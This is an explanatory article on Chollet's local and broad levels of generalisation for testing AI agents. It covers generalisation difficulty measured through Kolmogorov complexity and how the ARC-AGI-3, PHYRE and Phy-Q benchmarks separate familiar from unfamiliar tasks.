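# Local and broad generalisation as two levels for testing AI agents

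## Chollet's levels of generalisation and the basic terms

Generalisation is the ability of a system to handle situations that differ from those it has already met. The concept is older than machine learning and originally described how well a statistical model performs on data not used to fit it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, described a spectrum of generalisation with three levels: local, broad and extreme. People who test AI agents have mostly adopted the local and broad levels. They use them to distinguish agents that can handle new examples of a familiar task from agents that can handle related tasks for which nobody prepared them.

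An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. It may control a robot, play a video game or click through a website. Suppose a company builds one for housework. Heating food is a *task*, and heating this potato in this kitchen is an *instance* of that task. The developers train the agent on thousands of instances drawn from a *training distribution*, which determines which kitchens and foods appear and how often. They score the agent on instances drawn from a *test distribution*. A *held-out set* is whatever the developers keep out of training and use only for scoring. It may consist of instances, such as heating a new potato in a new kitchen, or of whole tasks, such as cooling food.

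An agent's test results can depend on which tasks are held out from training. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent navigates by reading descriptions and typing commands. The researchers trained agents on four tasks (picking up an object, looking at one, cleaning one and heating one). They then tested them on held-out instances of those tasks and on two tasks absent from training, cooling an object and handling two objects at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, raised the success rate by more than 20 points over prompting alone on three of the four familiar tasks. On the two unfamiliar tasks, the trained agent succeeded 58.1 and 36.0 per cent of the time, against 42.8 and 21.2 per cent for prompting. The training therefore carried over to the unfamiliar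 tasks, but the gains of about 15 points were smaller than on those three familiar ones.

### Skill without the ability to adapt

In 2019, researchers usually judged an AI system by how well it did a chosen task, such as chess, Go or image recognition. Chollet accepted this when the task was all that anyone wanted from the system, but he objected to treating the score as evidence of broader ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that also apply to other tasks, whereas a program can reach the same skill using methods that work only for chess. In the 1970s, Allen Newell, a psychologist and computing pioneer, had hoped that a chess-playing machine would need planning, learning and much else that human reasoning involves. By the time IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers had learned how to build a chess machine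 but little about human thought.

The problem, in Chollet's phrase, is that developers can "buy" skill, using either priors or training data. *Priors* are the knowledge a system has before it starts to learn a task. An engineer can work out how to do the task and write the solution down as rules, in which case the system's performance shows only the engineer's intelligence. For training data, Chollet's limiting case is a lookup table that stores past situations with the right action for each, and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. Given unlimited practice data, such a table could master any video game, but it would still have almost no power to adapt. His real-life example was OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. It beat top human players, but only in a restricted version with 16 characters instead of the full game's 100-plus.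 Within days of its opening to the public, players well below champion level had found strategies that reliably beat it.

Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, makes the same argument with an everyday example. A brand-new problem can distinguish a student who understands the subject from one who has memorised the past three years of exam questions. It is hard to define what counts as brand-new, and the levels of generalisation are an attempt to do so.

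### From no generalisation to extreme generalisation

Some programs work perfectly without generalising at all. Chollet's example is a program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possible board, so no board can be new to it. Likewise, a sorting algorithm that has been proven correct handles every list without "generalising" to any of them. Generalisation, as Chollet uses the word, requires some uncertainty, meaning information that neither the system nor its maker could have in advance.

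**Local generalisation**, which Chollet also calls robustness, means handling new instances of a known task, given many training examples from the same distribution. For example, an image classifier generalises locally if it trains on thousands of labelled photos of cats and dogs and then correctly labels new ones. The definition also covers a well-defined set of known tasks, so the number of tasks does not determine the level. If an agent has practised fifty household jobs, a test on new instances of those same jobs is still a test of local generalisation.

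**Broad generalisation**, or flexibility, means handling a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations the system's makers did not foresee. Chollet likens it to human-level ability in a single field of activity, such as driving or housework. His examples include a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can pass Wozniak's coffee test by entering a random kitchen and making a cup of coffee.

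**Extreme generalisation** means handling entirely new tasks in unfamiliar domains that share only abstract features with past experience. In 2019, Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent species. He argues that even human generality has limits. People can easily find close to the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

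Local and broad generalisation differ mainly in the kind of variation a system can handle, which Chollet describes as *known unknowns* for local generalisation and *unknown unknowns* for broad generalisation. A known unknown is a kind of variation that the developers expect, although they cannot say what form it will take in the next case. The developers of a pet classifier, for example, know that lighting and camera angle will vary, and can collect photos until the training set covers the range densely. An unknown unknown is a variation that the developers did not anticipate. *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of a leopard-print sofa, which a model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, will classify as a leopard. Training the model on more photos of leopards from more angles would not have prevented this error.

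It can be hard to say which kind of unknown a test contains. According to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie* (2026), a Polish technology report, Apple trained a robot control system in 1,000 virtual homes and then reached 91 per cent success in real ones. The real homes were new to the robot, but developers who simulate 1,000 homes expect homes to differ, so an odd floor plan is a known unknown to them, and much of that 91 per cent may be local generalisation. A robotic arm built by a team in Edinburgh and described by The Engineer comes closer to the spirit of the coffee test. It looks for a mug by working out how to open drawers with mechanisms it has never encountered, and then measures out the coffee. WFTV, a Florida broadcaster, still describes everyday homes as a difficult test for robots, particularly when things move around while the robot is working.

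Chollet wrote in 2019 that even the most advanced AI systems of the time arguably fell short of broad generalisation. His textbook places a turning point in 2024, when the leading systems began to search for solutions, or to adjust their own parameters, during the test. In March 2026, frontier systems scored below 1 per cent on a set of unfamiliar games that the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced in *ARC-AGI-3*. By September, one model had scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

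### New to the system, or new to its developers as well

The phrase "situations it has not met before" is ambiguous, because a system's developers may have met situations that the system has not. Chollet therefore distinguishes two senses of generalisation. The first, *system-centric generalisation*, is success on situations the system has not met, regardless of what its developers knew. An engineer measures this by training a classifier on one batch of pet photos and scoring it on another. The score does not account for any knowledge about pets that the engineer built into the classifier.

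*Developer-aware generalisation* is success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have met, so the developer in effect counts as part of the system. Chollet gives the example of an engineer who studies a batch of photos and writes rules by hand to classify them. Because this classifier learns nothing, it makes no sense to ask which photos it has "seen", and a fair test uses photos that the engineer has not seen.

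Who has seen the test is a different question from how far the test lies from the training. The pet classifier and the household agent can illustrate the combinations:

| | New to the system only | New to the system and its developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Local test** | Cat and dog photos that the developers looked through and then kept out of training | Cat and dog photos that strangers took after the developers had finished |
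| **Test of related tasks** | Household tasks that the developers knew about but kept out of training | Household tasks that outside testers devised in secret |

The distinction also applies at the top of the spectrum, to humans, with evolution in the developer's place. Chollet points out that humans generalise in both senses. A person adapts quickly to situations that are new to that person, and people today cope with situations that none of their ancestors faced while the species evolved.

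The two questions overlap at one point. Broad generalisation by definition includes situations the makers did not foresee, and Chollet holds that a test of it has to use tasks unknown to both the developers and the system. The lower left cell of the table, which contains the ALFWorld experiment, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The agents in that experiment had never practised cooling, but the researchers knew from the start that the test included it, and such a set-up does not prevent developers from choosing a design that happens to suit cooling.

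### The parallel with intelligence testing

For a century, psychologists had also tried to measure something broader than performance on one task. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people's results on seemingly unrelated intelligence tests were correlated, and proposed a single underlying factor of general intelligence, the *g factor*. Later theories arrange human abilities in layers, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and skill at particular tasks at the bottom. Chollet compared his spectrum of generalisation with this hierarchy. Extreme generalisation corresponds to g, broad generalisation within a domain corresponds to a broad cognitive ability, and both local generalisation and the absence of generalisation correspond to task-specific skill.

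The parallel gave Chollet the method psychologists use to measure an ability, which they treat as a theoretical construct that nobody can observe directly. They infer it from results on a battery of varied tasks, and they assume that people do not practise for the test. That assumption fails for software, since developers can study the test items, solve the abstract problem themselves and program the solution. ANALOGY, a 1960s program for solving the geometric puzzles found in intelligence tests, was built in roughly this way.

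Adding more tasks does not fix this problem. By 2019 AI researchers had their own batteries of tasks, such as the Arcade Learning Environment for game-playing agents and GLUE for language systems, but everyone knew in advance which tasks they contained. Chollet thought that these batteries still measured skill, just across more tasks. He asked for batteries of tasks that neither the system nor its developers knew beforehand.

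It is unclear how far the parallel holds for machines. The g factor is a pattern in human test scores, and AI systems need not show it. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* examines whether AI systems that are better at some tasks will also be better at others, or whether systems can grow more powerful without growing more general. OpenAI Five, which was superb at one restricted game and useless at anything else, suggests that a system can be powerful without being general. Chollet advised against using the psychologists' list of abilities as a template for AI. His argument for unfamiliar test batteries does not depend on machines having a g factor, because it rests on the fact that developers can prepare a system for a test they have seen.

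### Why agent tests mostly use two levels

Local and broad tests are practical because a designer can often build both from one collection of tasks by changing what is held out of training. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study of agents in text-based environments, separates the two levels in a typical way. Its most basic test uses unseen tasks in the agent's training environment, while the more demanding one uses environments the agent has never entered. Results are easy to misread without such a distinction. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, finds that evaluations often conflate accuracy on narrow tasks with broad generalisability.

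Extreme generalisation is hard to test this way because Chollet describes it as covering an unknown range of tasks and domains, and a tester cannot draw a fair sample from a range that nobody can specify. He designed his own ARC puzzles to test broad generalisation. Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021) thought the physics puzzles in *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* could be used to test all three levels, but they measured only local and broad generalisation. They said they chose these two because researchers had studied local generalisation since the 1950s and were becoming more interested in broad generalisation.

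Two levels give only a coarse measure, and other scales have more. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out a five-step scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that runs from mastery of a single game to the whole range of human cognitive tasks. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, also use five steps, each further from a particular training example. They trained a small language model to imitate reference solutions to 64 programming problems until it solved 69 per cent of them. It solved 44 per cent when it had to answer the same problems in C++ instead of Python, the language it had trained on. When the researchers changed only the story around each problem, it solved 29 per cent, the same as before training. A second copy, trained by reinforcement learning to about the same level on the original problems, solved 43 per cent of the retold ones.

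## How different a test must be to count as broad

The definitions of local and broad generalisation do not specify how far a test must differ from training to count as broad. A household agent trained to heat food might face a new kitchen, then a new kind of oven, then a different job, with no obvious point at which the test becomes broad. Chollet proposed a measure of this distance called *generalisation difficulty*, which is roughly the share of the solution needed at test time that is missing from the simplest solution that worked perfectly in training. Nobody can calculate it exactly, but it leads to a usable rule for designing tests.

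### The length of the shortest program

The measure comes from algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s. Its central quantity is the Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, which Chollet writes as H(s). This is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string. A string of a million zeros has a low H, because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has an H of about a million bits, because with no pattern to exploit, the program has to include the whole record.

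A related quantity, H(s₁ | s₂), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s₁ when given s₂ as input, not counting the length of s₂. It expresses how much s₂ helps in producing s₁. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with the text of *Hamlet*. Someone who starts with nothing has to write out the whole play. Someone with an internet connection needs only a short command to download it, and a reader who has memorised it needs only the title.

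A computer program is a string, so the same quantity can measure how closely two programs are related. If program B is program A with one line changed, H(B | A) is small, no matter how long the programs are.

### The formula

In Chollet's set-up, a system first goes through a series of training situations, such as levels of a game, and receives feedback on its responses. He calls this series the *curriculum*. The system then produces a fixed program for the task, and the tester scores that program on new situations. The generalisation difficulty (GD) of the test is:

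GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

*TrainSol* is the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the training situations, and *Sol* is the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill in the test. A real system may produce neither program. The top of the fraction is the length of what someone would have to add to *TrainSol* to obtain *Sol*, and the bottom is the full length of *Sol*. The result lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the task, the curriculum and the level of skill that the tester demands.

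Chollet describes generalisation difficulty as the fraction of Sol that is "explained" by TrainSol, but his formula gives the fraction that TrainSol leaves *unexplained*. If the training solution contained the whole test solution, it would explain all of it, but the formula's numerator would be close to zero. The rest of his discussion agrees with the formula, since he assigns zero difficulty to a task whose simplest training solution also passes the test. His formula for priors does give an explained fraction, because it subtracts the unexplained part from the total before dividing.

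Suppose an agent has trained on many levels of a platform game. For each of the following tests, assume the shortest program that can pass it is 1,000 bits long. All the figures in this example are invented to show how the measure behaves.

| Test | Bits missing from the training solution | Generalisation difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New levels with the same rules | 10 | 0.01 |
| New levels with the left and right buttons swapped | 50 | 0.05 |
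| New levels in which gravity sometimes reverses | 400 | 0.40 |
| A card game | 950 | 0.95 |

### Why the simplest rule can fail

Chollet explains the idea with labelled points on a line. A program trains on two points: −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. One of the shortest rules that fits both is "x is greater than 0", but it mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is true. A nearest-neighbour program, which stores the training points and copies the label of the closest one, gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one. This program is longer than the rule because it has to contain both points and a procedure for comparing distances.

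The example shows that the shortest rule can discard information that later proves useful, but not that storing the data is always better. If −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have been right and nearest neighbour wrong. The nearest-neighbour program is also not necessarily the Sol of the formula, because a program that always answers "true" would pass a test with only this point. A tester would need many more points to get a meaningful value.

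Chollet argues that being prepared for an uncertain future makes a program longer, because it has to keep information that has had no use so far. This is his reply to the objection that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, seems to favour the short rule. He imagines a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest behaviour that would have maximised their supply of sweets up to that age, and who would be badly prepared for anything else.

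Ebtekar and colleagues defend a preference for short programs on the grounds that data alone can never determine what comes next. In their example, an unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range, and a learner sees that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0, but about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and equally many of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. A learner therefore has to favour some functions before seeing any data, and Ebtekar and colleagues argue for favouring those that short programs can compute.

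The two positions are closer than they look. Chollet objects to a system that keeps only the simplest rule, whereas Solomonoff induction, the ideal learner that Ebtekar and colleagues describe, combines the predictions of all programs that fit the data and gives shorter ones more weight. A slightly longer rule such as "x is greater than −0.3" would still influence its answer for the point −0.1.

### Taking account of what the system starts with

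The formula above covers system-centric generalisation, so it ignores any knowledge that the developers built in. Chollet's developer-aware version adds the initial system as a second input:

Developer-aware GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

*IS₀* is the complete system before it starts to train on the task, including its learning procedure and everything it has stored, so the same test can be demanding for one system and almost trivial for another. Suppose the developers of the platform-game agent gave it a physics module that can already handle reversed gravity, and that this cuts the missing part of the solution from 400 bits to 100. The difficulty of the gravity test then falls from 0.4 to 0.1 for their agent, but stays at about 0.4 for an agent that starts with nothing relevant.

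Chollet uses this version in his definition of intelligence. For each task, he multiplies the skill a system reaches by the developer-aware difficulty, then divides by the sum of the system's priors and experience. A system that starts with the whole solution to a task gets almost no credit for it, because the difficulty is close to zero.

The idea is closely parallel to one in the work of Ebtekar and colleagues, whose learner favours programs that are short *given all the information it already has*. For a pre-trained model, this information can include the training data or the model's weights. Many current agents run on language models trained on enormous amounts of text, so a large part of the solution to a supposedly new task may be in IS₀ from the start. Chollet accepted that measuring prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical, and he recommended comparing only systems with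 similar priors.

### Turning a game into a broad test

The formula supports a practical rule even without exact numbers. Chollet suggested that an independent arbiter could create several variants of an ordinary game without showing them to the developers. The developers would train their agent on the original game, and the agent would then have to learn the variants. A variant qualifies only if the simplest program that is optimal on the original game is not optimal on the variant.

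To see why, let TrainSol be the shortest program that plays the original game perfectly. If TrainSol also played the variant perfectly, it would already be a solution, so the generalisation difficulty would be zero and an agent could pass by learning only the original game. If TrainSol falls short on the variant, the agent has to work out the missing part of the solution for itself.

New levels of the same game usually don't meet this requirement. In a platform game, a program that can jump over any gap can also handle a level with gaps in different places. Chollet therefore classed tests such as CoinRun, which generates new levels of one game, as tests of local generalisation. New mechanics can meet the requirement. If gravity reverses, for example, a program that has only jumped upwards has no rule for what to do.

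A Dota 2 agent could train with 16 of the game's characters, as OpenAI Five did, and then learn to play characters it had never used. Strong human players can play well with a new character at the first attempt. Chollet considered a test with new characters simpler and weaker than the one he preferred, which was to move the agent to another game of the same genre, such as League of Legends or Heroes of the Storm. Developers could prepare for both of those games because they are public, so a strict version of his proposal would need games made for the test.

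The agent may practise on the variants, and its score depends on how much practice it needs to reach a set level of skill. An agent that masters a variant after years of simulated play would score worse than one that masters it in an afternoon. The tester adjusts each score for the variant's difficulty and averages the results over many original games.

The rule sets only a minimum. Swapping the left and right buttons would make the original program useless, but a tiny change would fix it, so few people would call the result a broad test. Chollet also wanted the variants to have "related-yet-novel gameplay" and a meaningful amount of generalisation difficulty, which leaves much to the arbiter's judgement.

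New levels can also be a harder test than they appear if the agent has trained on only a few. Suppose a list of the correct moves takes 100 bits per level, while a program that can play any level takes 1,000 bits. With five training levels, the shortest program that plays them all perfectly is a 500-bit list of moves, which is almost no help on a sixth level. With 200 training levels, the lists would take 20,000 bits, so the general program is much shorter. The difficulty of the same test then drops from near 1 to near 0. This fits the definition of local generalisation, which applies only when the training examples cover the distribution densely.

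### Why nobody can calculate the number

No procedure can compute H for every string. Any program that prints a string sets an upper limit on the string's H, equal to the program's length, but no procedure can establish arbitrarily high lower limits. If one could, a short program could use it to find a string with an H of at least a million bits and then print it. This is a contradiction, because the program would be far shorter than a million bits. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) uses a version of this argument to show that no computable function can even stay within a fixed distance of H.

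A ratio of two such lengths is even harder to estimate. Finding a shorter program for the top of the fraction lowers the estimate, while finding one for the bottom raises it, so more computing time does not necessarily bring the estimate steadily closer to the true value. *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (Bauwens and Blinnikov, 2020) studies a similar ratio, which compares two strings in both directions and also runs from 0 to 1. Its results imply that no computable method can guarantee an error below one half for every pair of strings, a limit that always answering "one half" already matches. This is a worst-case result about a different formula, so it does not rule out decent estimates for particular games, but it makes a general-purpose calculator for generalisation difficulty look very unlikely.

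The measured difficulty also depends on the choice of programming language. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes H by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between them, but Gurevich points out that this constant does not cancel in a ratio. In his example, a task with 1 bit on the top of the fraction and 100 on the bottom has a difficulty of 1/100. In a language where both lengths are a million bits greater, the ratio becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1. Gurevich accepts that agreeing on a single language with as little built into it as possible would avoid this in principle. His example is also extreme, but a program for a simple game may well be shorter than a translator between two languages, and then the choice of language could largely decide the result.

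Researchers who want numbers use substitutes for H. *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance* (Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi, 2009) describes the most common one, the size of a file after compression with an ordinary program. Researchers have used it to classify data and reconstruct evolutionary trees. It suits game-playing programs less well, because a compressor such as gzip looks for repeated text and would not detect that two differently written programs follow the same strategy. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes another substitute, from an intelligence test called the C-Test. The test's designer rated the difficulty of its sequence puzzles by Levin complexity, which includes a program's running time as well as its length and, unlike H, is computable.

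Even an exact value would not show where local generalisation ends, because Chollet gave no threshold. In the toy table, new levels at 0.01 are clearly a local test, but the formula does not determine whether reversed gravity at 0.40 is a broad one. This is one reason some researchers prefer graded scales. Chollet also acknowledged that he had not quantified the generalisation difficulty of his own ARC puzzles, and planned to estimate it from how well people did on each puzzle. He recommended that other test designers measure the difficulty if they could, and otherwise at least make clear which level they meant to test.

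### Where one task ends and another begins

Designers classify a test by asking whether it contains new instances of a known task or new tasks. The answer depends on what they count as one task. Chollet counts a whole game as a task, so to him a new level is a new instance. Many researchers in reinforcement learning use "task" more narrowly. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) discusses Procgen, a collection of games whose levels are generated by a program. Agents usually train on 200 levels of a game and then face the full range of levels. The survey treats a single level as "a specific task or environment instance". *Explore-Go* (2024), which proposes a training method for such agents, also uses "task" for whatever distinguishes one starting situation from another. In this usage, an agent that plays an unseen Procgen level has handled a new task,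 although the test is local by Chollet's standards.

The same problem arises with household agents. The ALFWorld agents that trained on heating objects were then tested on cooling them. Cooling is a new task if heating and cooling are separate tasks, but another instance of the same task if that task is "change the temperature of an object". Neither description is wrong, and the choice between them determines whether the test is broad or local, even though the agent has to do the same thing either way.

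One response is to report results at several boundaries. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses StrategyBench, a collection whose easiest split holds out only instances of tasks that appear in training. Other splits hold out subtasks, whole tasks that need related abilities, or broad categories of tasks. Readers can see how performance changes as the held-out unit grows, without accepting one definition of a task. But the designers still had to decide what belonged in each category, and another team might have sorted the same material differently.

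A general method for drawing these boundaries would need a theory of what tasks consist of. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016) concluded that no such theory existed yet and described what one should make possible, including breaking tasks into their parts and comparing similar and dissimilar tasks.

Generalisation difficulty avoids part of the problem because it compares what the agent met in training with what it meets in the test. The missing part of the program is the same length whether the tester calls cooling a new task or a new instance. Nobody can compute that length, so a careful tester has to describe what training and test have in common, and readers can infer little from the word "task" alone.

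### Comparing real programs

*ARC-AGI-3* applies the idea to actual programs. To check that the games in its set are distinct from one another, it compares them in pairs. For each pair, it considers one program for each game and a single program that could solve both. If the single program is at least 50 per cent shorter than the two separate programs combined, it treats the games as probably too similar.

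Suppose two games each have a solution 1,000 lines long. The separate solutions come to 2,000 lines, so a joint program of 1,000 lines or fewer would count against the pair. A game and a copy of it with different colours and layouts would fail, because the same program solves both. The check's main strength is that it depends on how the games work rather than how they look. It also needs only programs that people can write and measure. In a related rule, the designers required each game to contain several mechanics, and they avoided games that merely made one mechanic bigger or harder.

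The 50 per cent threshold is lenient. If all programs are as short as possible, a program that solves both games cannot be shorter than the longer of the two separate solutions, because it also solves each game. It can reach the threshold only if the two solutions are equally long and the joint program is no longer than either of them. In the example, a joint program of 1,050 lines would let the pair through, even though going from one game to the other takes only about 50 extra lines, for a generalisation difficulty of roughly 0.05. The check would also miss a small game entirely contained in a larger one. If their shortest solutions are 600 and 1,000 lines long, the threshold is 800 lines, but the joint program must have at least 1,000.

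The check is somewhat stricter with real programs, because people rarely find the shortest solution. A programmer writing a joint solution may find a method shorter than either of the originals, and the pair would then fail the check despite passing on the arithmetic. The result therefore depends partly on how concisely the programmers wrote each solution.

The check also compares games only with each other, whereas generalisation difficulty depends on how a test compares with an agent's training. Two games may have nothing in common and still both resemble something in a language model's training data. The designers tried to prevent this by avoiding similarities with existing games. However, measuring the difficulty for a particular agent would require comparing each game with everything the agent had learned beforehand, and outside testers seldom have access to that information.

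## Building a test with both levels: PHYRE and Phy-Q

Testers know much more about what an agent has learned when they train it themselves on puzzles they control. They can do this with PHYRE and Phy-Q, two collections of physics puzzles. Both start from *task templates*, puzzle designs that a program turns into many instances by moving the objects. A tester can hold out some instances of every template from training, or hold out whole templates, and compare the agent's scores in the two cases.

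### PHYRE's puzzles and splits

Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) built *PHYRE*, a two-dimensional simulated world of physics puzzles, at Facebook's AI laboratory. Each puzzle has a starting position and a goal, such as making a green ball touch a blue ball for at least three seconds. In each attempt, the agent adds one ball, choosing its position and size, and then gravity and collisions determine the outcome. In a harder set of puzzles, it adds two balls. If the attempt fails, the puzzle resets and the agent can try again, up to 100 times.

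Meta AI describes PHYRE's puzzles as simple for humans but hard for the AI techniques of the time. There are 25 templates for puzzles solved by placing one ball and 25 for those that need two, with 100 puzzles per template. Within a template, the goal stays the same while the objects' positions, sizes and angles vary. The designers tried to avoid templates with a "master solution", a single move that solves nearly all 100 puzzles, but admitted they could hardly prevent puzzles with the same design from sharing some solutions.

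Each test holds out 500 of the 2,500 one-ball puzzles, according to *DeepPHY* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses them. In the *within-template* test, the held-out puzzles come from templates the agent has practised. In the *cross-template* test, they are all the puzzles from five templates the agent has never seen. Bakhtin and colleagues divided the puzzles in ten ways for each test and averaged the results.

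PHYRE scores agents with a measure called AUCCESS, which is higher when they need fewer attempts. It is a weighted average of the percentages of puzzles that an agent solves within *k* attempts, for every *k* from 1 to 100. Each percentage has a weight of log(*k* + 1) − log(*k*), which shrinks as *k* grows. An agent that solved every puzzle at the first attempt would score 100. One that always needed two attempts would score 85, and one that always needed eleven would score 48.

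### How PHYRE's first agents did

Bakhtin and colleagues compared random guessing with four trained agents. One tried thousands of random moves on the training puzzles and memorised which had worked most often. Another was a deep Q-network, a neural network that predicts whether a given move will solve a given puzzle. The other two were versions of these agents that also updated after each test puzzle.

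| Agent | One ball, familiar templates | One ball, new templates | Two balls, familiar templates | Two balls, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Memorised moves | 2.4 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Memorised moves with continued learning | no gain | 22.8 | no gain | 4.9 |
| Deep Q-network | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| Deep Q-network with continued learning | no gain | 56.2 | no gain | 39.6 |

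On new templates, the network's score fell by about half with one ball and by about two thirds with two. In the one-ball set, random guessing did almost equally well on familiar and new templates, so the new ones were not much harder to solve by luck. Most of the network's drop must come from training that did not carry over to the new templates.

Bakhtin and colleagues write that familiar templates were much easier for every agent except the random one, but in their table the memorising agent scores 2.4 on familiar one-ball templates and 18.5 on new ones. They do not explain why it did so much worse than chance on templates it had practised, so its results are poor evidence of how well an agent can do with memorised moves.

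Continued learning considerably improved the network's scores on new templates, but it also made the later puzzles from each template partly a test of local generalisation. Each held-out template supplies 100 test puzzles, so by the time the agent reaches the last one, it may have learned from 99 others with the same design.

The cross-template score also depends heavily on which templates the tester holds out. Across the ten divisions of the one-ball puzzles, the ordinary network scored between 75.9 and 79.7 on familiar templates, but between 19.0 and 46.5 on new ones. Some groups of templates were harder in general, since random guessing scored between 3.8 and 22.5, but this cannot fully explain the network's varying scores on new templates. Random guessing scored more than twice as high in the network's worst division as in its second worst.

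Later systems improved on these results unevenly. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) lists a best one-ball score of 86 on familiar templates. The best score on new templates, excluding the original network's results with continued learning, was 56, from a different system. Only one team had published new results for two balls. Its system scored 77 on familiar templates but 24 on new ones, barely above the original network's 23.

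Both tests depend on the agent having trained on PHYRE. In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues gave the puzzles to 17 general-purpose models that accept images and text. They did not train the models on any template, so they had no trained templates to separate from new ones and pooled the two test sets. The best of these models, all from 2025 or earlier, solved 23.1 per cent of the puzzles with up to ten attempts at each. This result measures how well the models handle PHYRE, but it cannot separate local from broad generalisation.

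### Phy-Q's scenarios and templates

Phy-Q, by Xue and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2023. It applies Chollet's terms "local" and "broad" to a copy of the video game Angry Birds made for research. The player fires birds from a slingshot and has to destroy every pig in a level. Blocks and platforms may shield the pigs. The blocks can slide, topple or break, and their weight and friction depend on whether they are wood, ice or stone.

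The main addition to PHYRE's design is the *scenario*, a group of templates that a player can solve with one physical rule. In the rolling scenario, for example, the rule is to roll something round into the pig. Xue and colleagues chose 15 scenarios, drawing on what infants learn about objects and on what robots need to do safely. Some involve movements such as falling, sliding and bouncing. Others require the player to pick an object of the right weight or shape, clear a path before attacking, or fire a second bird at the right moment.

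The researchers designed 75 templates by hand, between two and eight for each scenario, because existing Angry Birds level generators did not build levels around a rule. A new program then produced 100 levels from each template, or 7,500 in all, by moving the template's objects within a set range and adding other objects at random positions as distractions.

Small changes like these could easily spoil a level. If the program moved a pig out from behind its shelter, the player could hit it with a bird and would not need to roll anything. The designer of each template therefore wrote constraints for it into the program. These can specify which objects a bird must be able to hit directly, which must stay out of reach, and where objects may go. The distractions must not change the solution either. Two levels from one template may need different shots, but the same rule solves both.

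### Why players get help with aiming

A player can understand how to solve a puzzle and still fail because of poor aim. Xue and colleagues compare this to snooker, where planning the cue ball's path and striking it accurately are separate skills. They wanted to measure only the planning. Demanding precision would also make the comparison between people and computers unfair, because people predict motion imprecisely and need practice to aim well.

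Phy-Q therefore gives agents a module that helps them plan a bird's flight, and it shows human players the bird's path on the screen. Its templates also require the bird only to hit the right object, not an exact point on it. The volunteers were not experienced Angry Birds players, yet they needed an average of only 1.86 attempts per level, which suggests that aiming was not very difficult.

PHYRE has no such help. Every puzzle must have a solution that still works if the added ball moves by half a pixel, but that is a small margin in a picture 256 pixels wide. Xue and colleagues object that a PHYRE player who knows what to do may still need several attempts to do it. A low score could reflect poor precision instead of poor reasoning.

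Help with aiming makes the levels in two of the scenarios too easy, because the agent only has to hit the pig, once or several times. These levels then require very little reasoning, and Xue and colleagues leave them out of their overall score.

### The rolling scenario at both levels

For the local test, Xue and colleagues train an agent on 80 levels from one template and test it on the other 20, repeating this for each of the 75 templates. For the broad test, they train an agent on some of the templates in a scenario and test it on the rest. Across all scenarios, they use 41 templates for training and 34 for testing.

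*Hi-Phy* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of Phy-Q, had only the broad test. It left out the local test because a good score might reflect the template itself, for instance if its solution was simple or easy to find by trial and error. Phy-Q includes both, so a reader can see whether an agent that fails the broad test has at least learned to handle single templates.

The rolling scenario has six templates:

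| What has to roll | Surface | Position of the pig | Use in the broad test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bird | Ramp | Out of direct reach | Training |
| A round object | Flat | Behind something that blocks the path | Training |
| A round object | Ramp | Behind something that blocks the path | Training |
| The bird | Flat | Out of direct reach | Testing |
| A round object | Not specified | Out of direct reach | Testing |
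| A round object | Ramp | Out of direct reach | Testing |

In the local test, an agent might practise on 80 levels where it must roll a round object down a ramp into a pig whose path is blocked. The 20 test levels have the same design, but the objects are in other places and the distractions are different. An agent could do well by learning roughly where to shoot in that layout, without learning anything about rolling that would help it elsewhere.

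In the broad test, the agent practises on all three training templates and then must solve levels from the other three. In one of these, it must roll the bird along a flat surface. During training, it has only rolled the bird down a ramp and a round object along a flat surface. Judging by the descriptions, everything in the test templates appears somewhere in training, and only the combinations are new.

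The broad test is less thorough in some other scenarios. The timing scenario has only two templates, so the agent trains on one and is tested on the other. A failure there could easily be due to a peculiarity of either template.

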